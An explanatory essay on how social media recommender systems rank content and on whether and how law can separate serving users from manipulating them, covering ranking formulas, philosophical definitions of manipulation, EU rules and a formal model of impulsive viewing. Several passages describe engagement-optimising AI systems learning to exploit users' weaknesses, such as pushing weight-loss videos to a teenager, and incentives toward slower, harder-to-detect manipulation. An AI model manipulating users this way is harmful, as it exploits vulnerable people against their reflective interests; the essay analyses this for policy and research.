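# Telling good recommendation from manipulative recommendation: vague standards, selective enforcement and specific design rules

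## What does a recommender system do, and where does the dispute begin?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what that user will do. The items can be posts, videos, songs, products, advertisements or accounts to follow. *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), notes that one platform may run many such systems, with separate ones for the main feed, the comments, notifications or the video that plays next.

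Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted recommenders in the 2010s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that people and organisations could not navigate the present volume of information without some filter of this sort. But a filter is supposed to pick what is relevant, and Hildebrandt asks to whom it should be relevant. Different things may be relevant to the user, the advertiser who pays and the platform that collects the money.

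Most large platforms earn their money from advertising. Laura Edelson and co-authors, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explain that YouTube and TikTok mostly charge advertisers by the view, while Facebook and X more often charge for clicks and purchases. YouTube and TikTok therefore gain when people stay longer, and Facebook and X gain when people do more. All four tune their feeds to engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. Engagement is easy to count and often a fair guide to what people enjoy, but people also produce it when they cannot put the phone down. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

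Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024. Many such proposals restrict algorithms or personalisation in general. It is harder to forbid only manipulative recommendation. A rough definition of this, itself disputed, is recommendation that gets engagement by exploiting a weakness in the user's decision-making.

### From a large pool to an ordered feed

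The platforms build their feeds in much the same way. A service may hold millions of items, and the model that scores them carefully is too slow to run on all of them while the user waits, so a faster process first gathers a set of candidates. Facebook's feed starts from everything that the user's friends, Pages and groups have posted and narrows it to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). For Reels, Facebook's short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (2026) gives 10 to 100. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025 backwards from the finished timeline and reports about 1,700 candidates.

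For each candidate, models then estimate what this user would do on seeing it. X's ranking model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as liking and replying. Meta has more than 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed. Its models for Reels estimate how long the user will watch, whether they will reach the end, and whether they will skip the video, hide it or ask for less of the same. The estimates come from past behaviour. Narayanan, in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, reduces the method to the question of how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. Nobody programs in a theory of what makes a video good or hard to resist. The estimates are also rough. By his figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

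All these predictions have to become a single number. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop at which people from seven platforms compared notes with academics. They describe the core of the usual method as a linear combination:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction, such as the chance of a like or the expected watch time in seconds. Each w is a weight that sets how much that prediction counts. The full formula often adds hundreds of terms and adjustments to this basic form.

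Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, in 2023. Narayanan pointed out at the time, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, that the formula was not in the code because staff change the weights so often that the company stores them separately. Bekavac and Mayer cite one set of weights from that release in which a reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the person who wrote the post engaged with it. The 2025 code has places for 30 weights, but they all default to zero and the real values are stored elsewhere.

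Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score and inserts the advertisements. It may also hold back a third video in a row or a second post from the same person.

### Two videos and three predictions

Suppose a service has two videos left to rank for one user. One is a compilation of strangers shouting at each other in car parks, and the other shows how to fix a dripping tap. Each video gets one point per second of predicted watch time, plus 100 points multiplied by the predicted chance of a like, so a 4% chance adds 4 points. These numbers are invented.

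| | Shouting | Tap repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted watch time | 50 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Predicted chance of a like | 4% | 5% |
| Score from watch time and likes | 50 + 4 = 54 | 35 + 5 = 40 |
| Predicted chance of "yes, worth my time" | 20% | 70% |
| Score with 40 points for a "yes" | 54 + 8 = 62 | 40 + 28 = 68 |

When the service ranks the videos only by predicted watch time and likes, the video of shouting comes first. When it also factors in how likely the user is to answer yes to the survey question "Was this worth your time?", the order reverses, even though the videos and the user are the same.

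The ranking depends on the survey's weight of 40. Below 28 the shouting video stays on top, and above 28 the tap video does. Someone at the company has to pick the weight, and in doing so decides how many seconds of watching a user's approval is worth. Leaving the survey out doesn't avoid the decision, since that gives it a weight of zero. Showing the newest posts first doesn't avoid it either, and Moehring and colleagues observe that this order rewards spam-like behaviour. Every weighting reflects a view about what is good for the user, though in many cases nobody wrote that view down.

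The choice of question matters as much as the weight. If the service had asked "Was this entertaining?", the predicted chance of a yes might have been 65% for the shouting and 40% for the tap, and the shouting would have won by 80 to 56. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants had often found large differences of this kind, for instance between asking whether people like a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". They also acknowledge that a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question to justify a controversial change.

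The survey is meant to measure the user's endorsed preference, meaning what they would want from the service on reflection rather than what draws them in the moment. Economists and computer scientists have formal models of how the two differ. A survey answer is imperfect evidence of the endorsed preference, and a predicted answer is weaker still. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2.

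Companies do add such terms. Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019, according to Meta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021), and the predicted answer is now one of the many inputs to its feed. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer version for short video. Each day, in a random share of viewing sessions, the company asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale of one to five. A small model learns to predict the answers, and its output enters the final formula, which modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and pushes down those with a low one. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

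In this case, users' answers and the company's figures improve together. Meta also reports better retention, meaning that more people keep coming back, for every use it has made of the model. These results don't show what Meta would do with a survey term that pleased users but reduced visits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can pursue a goal in the ranking formula, in the short test that decides whether a change launches, in a team's targets for the next six to twelve months, or in the headline figures for the whole firm. A survey can be part of the formula while daily visits decide what launches. So "this platform maximises engagement" may be false of the formula but true of the company, and people who argue over the sentence may agree on the facts.

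### The features around the ranking

The ranking determines which item comes next, while other parts of the product affect how easy it is to stop. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and infinite scroll keeps adding items so that the page has no end. Notifications prompt the user to return later. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero after a missed day. Recent laws and proposals use the term "addictive design" for features said to encourage compulsive or excessive use. This category overlaps with dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as requiring a phone call to cancel a subscription that took one click to start.

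The ranking and these features are worth distinguishing because a company can change either one without changing the other. It could switch off autoplay, for example, without changing any of the weights in the ranking. Different people also work on them. Narayanan writes that social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but that their expertise goes into the interface, while the ranking is largely a search for patterns in behaviour.

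The recommender and the interface are not completely separate. A recommender chooses which video autoplays and which notification goes out, and the interface shapes the data the recommender receives. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so users reveal many times a session how long they were willing to watch. Edelson and co-authors treat this as a deliberate part of the design.

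It is also unclear which features should be considered suspect. *Exploratory study of Addicting Design* (Sinders and Gad el Rab, 2026), written for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, lists 19 features and principles that may facilitate addiction. The list includes infinite scroll and notifications, but also showing users what they like and making it easy to connect with friends, which are common reasons for joining a social network. Banning everything on the list would therefore outlaw much of what makes a social network worth having. Sinders and Gad el Rab accept that some items serve users, and they attribute the harm to the combination of several features. They also note that "digital addiction" is not a recognised disorder and has no agreed definition.

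### What a regulator has to settle

A lawmaker who wants to ban manipulative feeds has to define them, and in the example of the two videos, it is not clear that a feed that ranks the shouting video first would qualify. The user watches it for 50 seconds and would probably say afterwards that it was not worth watching. This may be exploitation, or the user may have been tired after work and wanted a minute of nonsense. A definition has to separate these cases or explain why it need not.

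Someone then has to find out which side a given feed falls on. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where X's running code depends on something the company has not released. The production weights are among them, so outsiders can see which actions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. European regulators can demand more than X chose to publish. Even the full weights would not be enough, because the same weights can give one user tap repairs and another car parks. Access to data does not guarantee an answer either. When Meta checked its older rules of thumb for spotting users' interests against survey responses, only 48.3% of the videos the rules had marked as a match were one. The newer model reached 63.2%. Meta had all of its own data and was testing only what interests people, which is easier to identify than what exploits them.

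The remaining problem is to write the law so that different officials and judges would apply it alike and a company could predict their decisions. Drafters can choose between two basic forms, a standard and a specific rule. A standard is a legal norm in general terms whose content officials and courts settle case by case, after the conduct. An order to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and so is a ban on "manipulative recommendation". A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a specific rule, because drivers know the limit in advance and a camera can check whether they keep to it. The equivalent for online services is a design rule, which specifies a feature, default or limit in advance, such as a requirement to switch autoplay off by default for children. An inspector can check compliance with a design rule without judging whether the service manipulated anyone.

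Legal theorists have long argued over whether rules or standards work better. The speed limit catches a careful driver doing 55 on an empty street at dawn and misses a reckless one doing 50 on ice. An officer applying the standard can get both cases right, if he has good judgment and treats every car alike. Rules for feeds misfire in similar ways. Moehring and colleagues point out that a duty to show only posts from accounts the user follows makes no sense on a service where nobody follows anybody, and that rules which treat all engagement the same don't distinguish a long, considered comment from idle scrolling. An autoplay rule would be simple to check, but under the first of the two formulas above, the shouting video would still be 14 points ahead.

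## What would make a recommendation manipulative?

Philosophers have been trying to define manipulation since the late 1970s, mostly with people in mind, such as a guilt-tripping father, a pushy salesman or Iago. They broadly agree that it differs from both giving someone reasons and forcing them, but they agree on little else, and legislators have put the word into statutes despite this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also describes a significant minority who think no definition will work.

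Four invented cases make it easier to compare the definitions:

- A music service builds a new playlist every Monday. The listener loves it, has found a dozen favourite bands through it and has no idea how it works.
- A video-sharing app counts down five seconds and starts the next video. It is half past midnight, and the viewer had meant to be asleep by twelve.
- A fifteen-year-old pauses on a few videos about losing weight. The feed shows her more, and within a week they make up much of what she sees.
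- A language app displays a streak of 212 days. The learner does a one-minute exercise at ten to midnight so as not to lose it.

### Hidden influence

Writers on technology most often cite the definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who hold that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of, typically by finding and targeting a weakness in how they make decisions. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) repeats their example of a leaked strategy document, according to which Facebook could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". An advertiser could then reach them at that moment. Facebook denied doing this.

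The diet videos fit this definition best. The girl does not know that her pauses changed the feed, and the pauses may well reflect a worry about her body. Autoplay and the streak do not fit, because neither is hidden. The autoplay countdown runs in the middle of the screen, and the app shows the streak of 212 on its home page.

The playlist is harder to judge because its listener cannot say why any given song is on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people don't understand them. A person might not know how the system decides, how the company trained it, or that a system is operating at all, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. If not knowing how the system decides is enough, every recommender is covert, and the playlist avoids being manipulative only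 because liking a certain kind of guitar music is not a weakness.

Klenk (2021) argues that the definition is also too narrow, because people can be manipulated even when they recognise the influence. In one example, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She sees what he is doing but still cancels the trip. In Klenk's online version, an expert in targeted advertising who is about to turn thirty keeps seeing adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision about children.

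Klenk's deeper objection is that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether a company manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert its users were. Lawmakers who accept this definition may prefer to educate the public, which is politically easier than restraining companies. In the case of the diet videos, a label that read "You are seeing this because you watched similar videos" might clear the company, even though the girl would keep seeing the videos.

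Carroll and colleagues nonetheless think that covertness is probably necessary. They argue that an influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Neither term fits the viewer at half past midnight. She knows about the countdown and doesn't welcome it, but she could stop it with one tap, so it is odd to call it coercion.

### Getting around deliberation

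Many people would say that the countdown is manipulative because it bypasses the viewer's judgment, whether or not she notices, but this is hard to turn into a definition. Read literally, "bypassing reason" covers little besides hypnosis, while a looser reading also covers the photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet or a candidate dressing up for a job interview.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open. He suggests that a distinguishing mark of manipulation is that people often feel betrayed afterwards, and with good reason. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect this capacity, which is no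 more precise.

Autoplay fits Sunstein's definition fairly well. A viewer who had to press a button for the next video would have a moment to think about the time, and the countdown takes most of that moment away. The diet videos fit too. For choosing a song, almost no deliberation is presumably sufficient, so the playlist isn't manipulative. Klenk objects that this answer depends on a prior theory of which influences are appropriate, which the definition doesn't supply. People who think an evening's viewing deserves about as much thought as a song will conclude that autoplay isn't manipulative either.

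The philosopher Robert Noggle gave a more definite account in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that mental states have standards they can fall short of, and that manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something that matters little for the choice at hand. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure as well as trickery. In the new version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and one kind of mistake is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. The encyclopedia leaves open whether pressure works this way.

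The playlist induces no mistake on Noggle's account. The diet videos probably do, because they fix the girl's attention on her weight and may make her feel unwarranted shame. Whether autoplay induces a mistake depends on the viewer. The woman who had decided to sleep acts against her own judgment, while a student on holiday who sees the same countdown at the same hour makes no mistake. The company may be unable to tell which viewer it has.

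Even philosophers who share Noggle's general approach would disagree about whether the streak is manipulative. The learner's dread of losing a number on a screen is arguably out of proportion to its value, but the dread gets her to practise her Spanish, which she has good reason to do. Anne Barnhill counts an influence as manipulative only if the lapse it causes is of a kind that typically goes against the person's self-interest, which would rule out the app. Massimo Renzo also counts getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, so the app may be manipulating her on his view.

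### What the user wants to want

Another approach is to compare what a feed gets people to do with the preferences they endorse. Philosophers often discuss these preferences as second-order desires, following Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wishes he didn't. Brown applies this distinction to recommender systems as part of an account of authenticity, or being true to oneself, not as a definition of manipulation. The distinction is still relevant because one complaint about manipulation is that it leads people to act in ways they would not endorse on reflection.

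Brown borrows the economist Amartya Sen's argument that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences. An observer who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another packet. Twelve seconds spent on a video are just as ambiguous, and Brown lists six possible explanations. The user may like such videos and want more. The video may have caught their eye even though they had no preference either way, would rather have had the one they skipped, or thought both a waste of time and wanted a third kind. They may also have been hate-watching, or have stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them.

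A system that records only the twelve seconds has to treat all six alike, and Brown concludes that current recommenders work against second-order desires by design. That conclusion is too strong for a service that also uses survey answers in its ranking, as Facebook does.

Judging the four cases by endorsed preferences gives the result most people would expect in three of them. The listener is glad of the playlist, and the viewer would rather have been asleep. The learner wants to be someone who practises every day, and she may be grateful for the streak, at least until she is down to one-minute exercises that teach her nothing. But by this standard there may be no objection to the diet videos, the most worrying of the four cases. If someone asks the girl to think it over, she may answer that she wants to be thinner, that she wants to want it, and that the videos help.

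One might reply that the feed gave her this desire. Brown accepts that people construct some of their preferences only when something prompts them to, and describes users who came to understand themselves better through what a feed showed them, including a journalist who realised that she was bisexual. It would be hard to credit the feed for the journalist's realisation and blame it for the girl's desire without some view about which desires are good for people. Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty when they suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month. They think this would help, but add that respecting some of the wishes people express may be unethical.

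The comparison would also classify too much as manipulative. A good thriller keeps people up well past when they meant to sleep, but nobody proposes making it illegal to write one.

| | Hidden influence on a weakness | Too little appeal to deliberation | Induces a mistake | Conflicts with second-order desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved playlist | No | Only if choosing a song calls for thought | No | No |
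| Autoplay after midnight | No | Yes, to a degree | Yes, if the viewer had decided to sleep | Yes, if the viewer had decided to sleep |
| Diet videos | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not |
| Language streak | No | To a degree | Disputed | Usually not |

No two columns are the same, so a regulator's choice of definition would decide most of the hard cases. The regulator would still have to establish the user's state of mind.

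### Incentive and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four elements from which one could build a definition of manipulation by AI systems: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They ask how anyone would measure each, but do not propose a definition of their own.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. One way to look for an incentive is to draw a diagram of causes and check whether it contains a path of this form:

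recommendation → user's later state → later reward

A recommender that learns to maximise total watch time over a month can gain by showing something today that makes the user easier to retain next week, even if it slightly reduces watch time now, whereas one that learns to maximise only the next click gains nothing by doing this. Carroll and colleagues point out that some platforms were considering longer-term goals partly to reduce clickbait, and that the change could allow slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

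An incentive to manipulate is, by itself, weak evidence of manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a system without one could still manipulate someone by chance. All four example services, including the one with the playlist, have a commercial reason to bring their users back, so that incentive doesn't separate the good cases from the bad. Changing incentives may still be a good way to prevent manipulation.

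Harm looks like a more promising test, since it is what most people are worried about, but it depends on a comparison, and choosing the comparison is partly a choice about values. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Without these recommendations, the girl might have had a random feed, the newest posts, a rival's app or no app at all. She is probably worse off than she would be with no app, but she may be no worse off than she would be on a rival's feed that learns from the same pauses.

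One late night caused by autoplay does little damage, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that the cumulative harm can be significant, up to the loss of years to mindless scrolling. Some influence that looks manipulative does good. Far more people are registered as organ donors when they have to opt out, largely because of inertia.

### When nobody chose the tactic

Intent is the most difficult element. A manipulator usually has a plan. With the diet videos, engineers built a system to predict watch time, and the system detected that this girl stops for videos about losing weight. Nobody at the company chose the topic or the girl, and quite possibly nobody knew. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require the influence to be intentional, so on a strict reading, the clearest case of hidden influence in the table was not manipulation.

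One response is to define intent in a way that a machine could meet. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as using some kind of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect a goal. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommended the same idea while the European Union was still drafting the Act. They wanted to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, without claiming that the software has a mind.

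Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has a more exact version with four conditions. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The feed could have shown the girl something else. It can observe that she watches, it predicted that she would, and her watching earns it a high score, so it intends her to watch. It doesn't measure or predict her distress, so it does not intend to distress her. The playlist system also meets all four conditions, so it intends its listener to listen. Ashton's conditions can establish intent to engage, but both the good and the bad recommendations have that intent.

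Another response is to attribute the intent to someone else. *Manipulation and the AI Act* mentions the intentions of the designers, the product and the user, and then the foreseeable effects, which shifts the question from intent towards something like negligence. The designers' intention is unlikely to settle much, because "increase watch time" sounds harmless. Foreseeability is a more useful test, because a company can foresee that a system which learns to hold attention will find some people's weak points, even if it cannot foresee what will happen to this particular girl. Once its own researchers have reported that this is happening, the company is choosing to let it continue. Marcia Baron argues similarly that a person can manipulate without being aware of an intent to do so, provided they intend to get their way and are reckless about how.

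Klenk goes furthest in this direction, arguing that people manipulate when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for it. They need not hide anything. This account fits an optimiser well. It still requires someone at the company to aim at the behaviour, which somebody did by making watch time the goal, but it doesn't require anyone to have chosen the diet videos.

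Unfortunately, Klenk's account also fits the playlist. The music service's influence was careless in Klenk's sense if the service would have used any pattern that kept the listener listening, whether or not the pattern had to do with what is good about the songs. Klenk can accept this, because on this account manipulation isn't wrong by definition, and parents may often be right to influence small children in the same way. But if "manipulation" in a statute covers every kind of careless influence, the statute needs a further test to identify the manipulation it forbids.

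### What European law adopted

Three EU laws in force contain general clauses, which are broad prohibitions that cover practices they don't name. The oldest is Article 5 of the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, and Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act have applied since February 2025.

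| | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Digital Services Act, Article 25 | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Traders dealing with consumers | Interfaces of online platforms | AI systems | AI systems |
| Conduct | Practice contrary to "professional diligence" | Design that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise impairs their decisions | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
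| Effect on the person | Less able to make an informed decision, and so likely to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken | Material distortion or impairment of "free and informed decisions" | Less able to make an informed decision, and so takes one they would not otherwise have taken | Material distortion of behaviour |
| Intent | Not required | Not required | "Objective" or "effect" is enough, but see "purposefully" | "Objective" or "effect" is enough |
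| Harm | None beyond the distorted decision | None specified | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The Digital Services Act and the AI Act largely do not require intent. The preamble to the Digital Services Act describes dark patterns as practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", a phrase that Ye also quotes in *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs*. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, an effect is enough, and the preamble adds that significant harm need not be intended. But a technique that is neither subliminal nor deceptive is covered only if it is "purposefully manipulative", a phrase the Act does not define. An optimiser that finds a tactic by itself arguably has no purpose, though one could equally argue, with Franklin and colleagues, that a systematic pattern is purpose enough.

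Hiddenness matters in these clauses for subliminal techniques and deception, but the other prohibitions can in principle cover open influence. The clauses mainly protect the person's decision, which puts them closest to Sunstein, and they share his difficulty because "materially" and "appreciably" leave as much open as "sufficiently" did. Both the Directive and Article 5(1)(a) also depend on what the person would otherwise have decided, so someone has to choose a comparison, just as in the definition of harm. None of the clauses expressly mentions endorsed preferences.

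The playlist is allowed under all of them. Article 5(1)(b) is the rule most likely to prohibit the diet videos, because age is a listed vulnerability and damage to a teenager's health could be significant harm. The Directive also strengthens the case against them, because its test is a practice's effect on the average member of a group that is vulnerable because of age, if the trader could reasonably foresee that effect. Article 25 applies less clearly. It governs how a platform designs, organises and operates its interface, but the Act defines "online interface" and "recommender system" separately, so a company could argue that the choice of the next video is not part of the interface.

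Autoplay is a hard case for the opposite reason. It is plainly part of the interface, but the viewer had all the information she needed and lacked the resolve to stop. A regulator could therefore make more use of the word "free" in Article 25 than of a clause about informed decisions. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act does not include being tired at half past midnight among its vulnerabilities. The threshold of significant harm would be hard to meet in any case, although the Act's preamble recognises harms that accumulate over time.

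The streak may fall outside Article 25, which applies only to online platforms. The Digital Services Act defines these as services that store their users' material and spread it to the public, and a language app that mostly teaches its own lessons doesn't do that. Article 25 also doesn't apply where the Directive does. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats the decision to keep scrolling through a feed as a transactional decision, and the more broadly one reads the Directive, the fewer practices Article 25 covers.

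### Is addictive design a kind of dark pattern?

Article 25 is often called the EU's ban on dark patterns, so it matters whether addictive design counts as one. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, and his examples were unintended purchases and sign-ups. Ye argues that addictive design is also a dark pattern. Legal definitions of the term vary, but Ye finds that they all describe designs that manipulate users, undermine their control over their own decisions, and leave them worse off.

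Ye argues that addictive design does all of this. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove natural stopping points, and unpredictable rewards keep people curious about the next swipe. Someone who opens the Chinese app WeChat to answer a message sees red dots that lead to friends' posts and short videos, and may tap them to relieve the unease they cause. Afterwards, people tend to blame their own lack of self-control. Ye also cites interviews by Chen and colleagues in which Chinese students estimated that they would use their phones 37% less without such features. The estimates ranged from 10% to 65% and were guesses about a hypothetical phone.

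Monge Roffarello and De Russis already use the broader category. Their typology contains eleven "attention-capture dark patterns", which exploit psychological weaknesses to increase time spent, visits or interactions against the person's will.

One argument for keeping the two apart starts from Ye's own account, which takes manipulation to be hidden influence. Autoplay and infinite scroll are not hidden. Ye answers that people stop noticing a familiar interface, but they also stop noticing door handles, which are not manipulative. Ye also describes dark patterns as intentional design choices, and counts recommender systems among the causes of addictive use. But a recommender system can end up promoting diet videos without anyone having chosen that result, whereas somebody deliberately made a hidden cancel button hard to find.

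A more important difference is that a dark pattern usually interferes with a single decision, and the user knows what they wanted. Someone looking for the cancel button wants to cancel, and a fair design makes that as easy as signing up. Article 25 names three practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, all concerning single decisions: giving one option more prominence, asking again after the user has answered, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Addictive design works over weeks or months and affects people differently, and there is no comparable standard for how much scrolling is fair. The same streak in a language app can annoy one learner every night and be the reason another learned Spanish. A flat ban makes sense for the hidden cancel button, but a default or an off switch would suit the streak better.

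Some features are both dark patterns and addictive design. If autoplay turns itself back on after the user has switched it off, or if the setting is four menus deep, that is a dark pattern on almost any definition, whatever one thinks of autoplay itself. The label fits worst when the effect comes from the ranking, because the user has no particular choice that the design could obstruct. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law treated dark patterns and addictive design as separate problems, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to address both.

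## Can engagement data show whether a user is being served or exploited?

The European clauses protect people's decisions, but a platform mostly records their behaviour. Anyone using those records has to infer what people wanted from what they did. Economists call this inference revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper could have bought pears for the same money but chose apples, she prefers apples. By the same reasoning, a viewer who could have swiped away but stayed for fifty seconds preferred to stay.

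Amartya Sen objected that a choice reveals a preference only if one already assumes something about why people choose as they do. If the smoker in Brown's example lights up at nine every evening whether he is content or ashamed, watching him for a year wouldn't show which he is any better than watching him for one evening. Collecting more clicks may make the problem worse. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural signals gathered in bulk disproportionately reflect fast, emotional responses, so ranking systems learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

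### Two selves and one session

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem formally. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. Like the host, the platform in the model is only trying to make people happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading what they want.

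The user in the model has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄ is the average value that system 2 gets from an item while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
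- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session starts with the items that system 2 wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of these on average, and each brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. If T is the length of the session and S is system 2's net benefit, the averages are:

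E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, system 2 doesn't open the app and both averages are zero.

The platform observes T but not S. When p is zero, a rise in span makes sessions longer and users better off, so revealed preference is a reasonable guide. When p is above zero, a longer session may mean that people want more or that they find it harder to stop. The value v̄ doesn't appear in the formula for time, so it affects the data only through the decision to open the app.

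### Two feeds with the same time on site

Suppose one app shows videos of home repairs and another shows videos of strangers shouting in car parks. The numbers are again invented. Both apps have W = 1 and v̄ = 4, so the first few shouting videos are as welcome as the repair videos. The repair app has q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, and the shouting app has q = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

Repairs: E[T] = 5 + 1 = 6 and E[S] = (5 × 3) − (1 × 1) = 14

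Shouting: E[T] = 2 + 4 = 6 and E[S] = (2 × 3) − (4 × 1) = 2

People watch six videos per session on both apps, but they wanted to watch five of the repair videos and only two of the shouting matches. A company could not tell from session lengths which app it was running, however many sessions it logged. In the model, the length of a session depends on two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p. The values of p and q are swapped between the apps, so both produce the same distribution of session lengths.

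Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several further observations that a platform could make. Applied to the two apps, they give these results:

| | Repairs | Shouting |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 6 videos | 6 videos |
| Videos the user wanted to watch | 5 | 2 |
| Average session if the app pauses after every video | 5 videos | 2 videos |
| Net benefit of a three-video session | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Net benefit of an eleven-video session | 26.6 | −0.6 |
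| User opens the app if the alternative is worth less than | 3.33 per video | 1.33 per video |

A company could estimate the number of wanted videos by asking people how long they had meant to stay. The row on pauses assumes that a pause always returns control to system 2, so that p falls to zero. The company would fill in the next two rows by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. Longer sessions of repair videos are always better for the user, while the benefit of shouting videos peaks at three videos and then falls. The last row covers the evenings when people stay away. Someone whose novel is worth 2 to them in the time one video takes would put it down to watch repair videos but not shouting videos.

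These observations still need interpreting. If pausing after every video cuts sessions from six videos to two, perhaps nobody wanted the other four. The company would presumably argue that people may have enjoyed a third but couldn't be bothered to press the button. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what a feature does and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

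### When longer sessions are good news

Suppose the company behind the shouting app keeps adjusting it to lengthen sessions, and every successful adjustment works by raising p. At p = 0.8, the average session is six videos and the user's net benefit is 2. At p = 6/7, or about 0.86, the session reaches eight videos and the benefit is zero. If p goes any higher, the user quits. The company would see session length climb steadily and then drop to zero, much as some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises time on the platform leaves the user with no net benefit.

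Moreishness isn't always bad. A funny presenter can make a repair video both harder to leave and more worth watching. If value rises fast enough with p, the user at first benefits as p increases, but that benefit peaks at a lower p than session length does.

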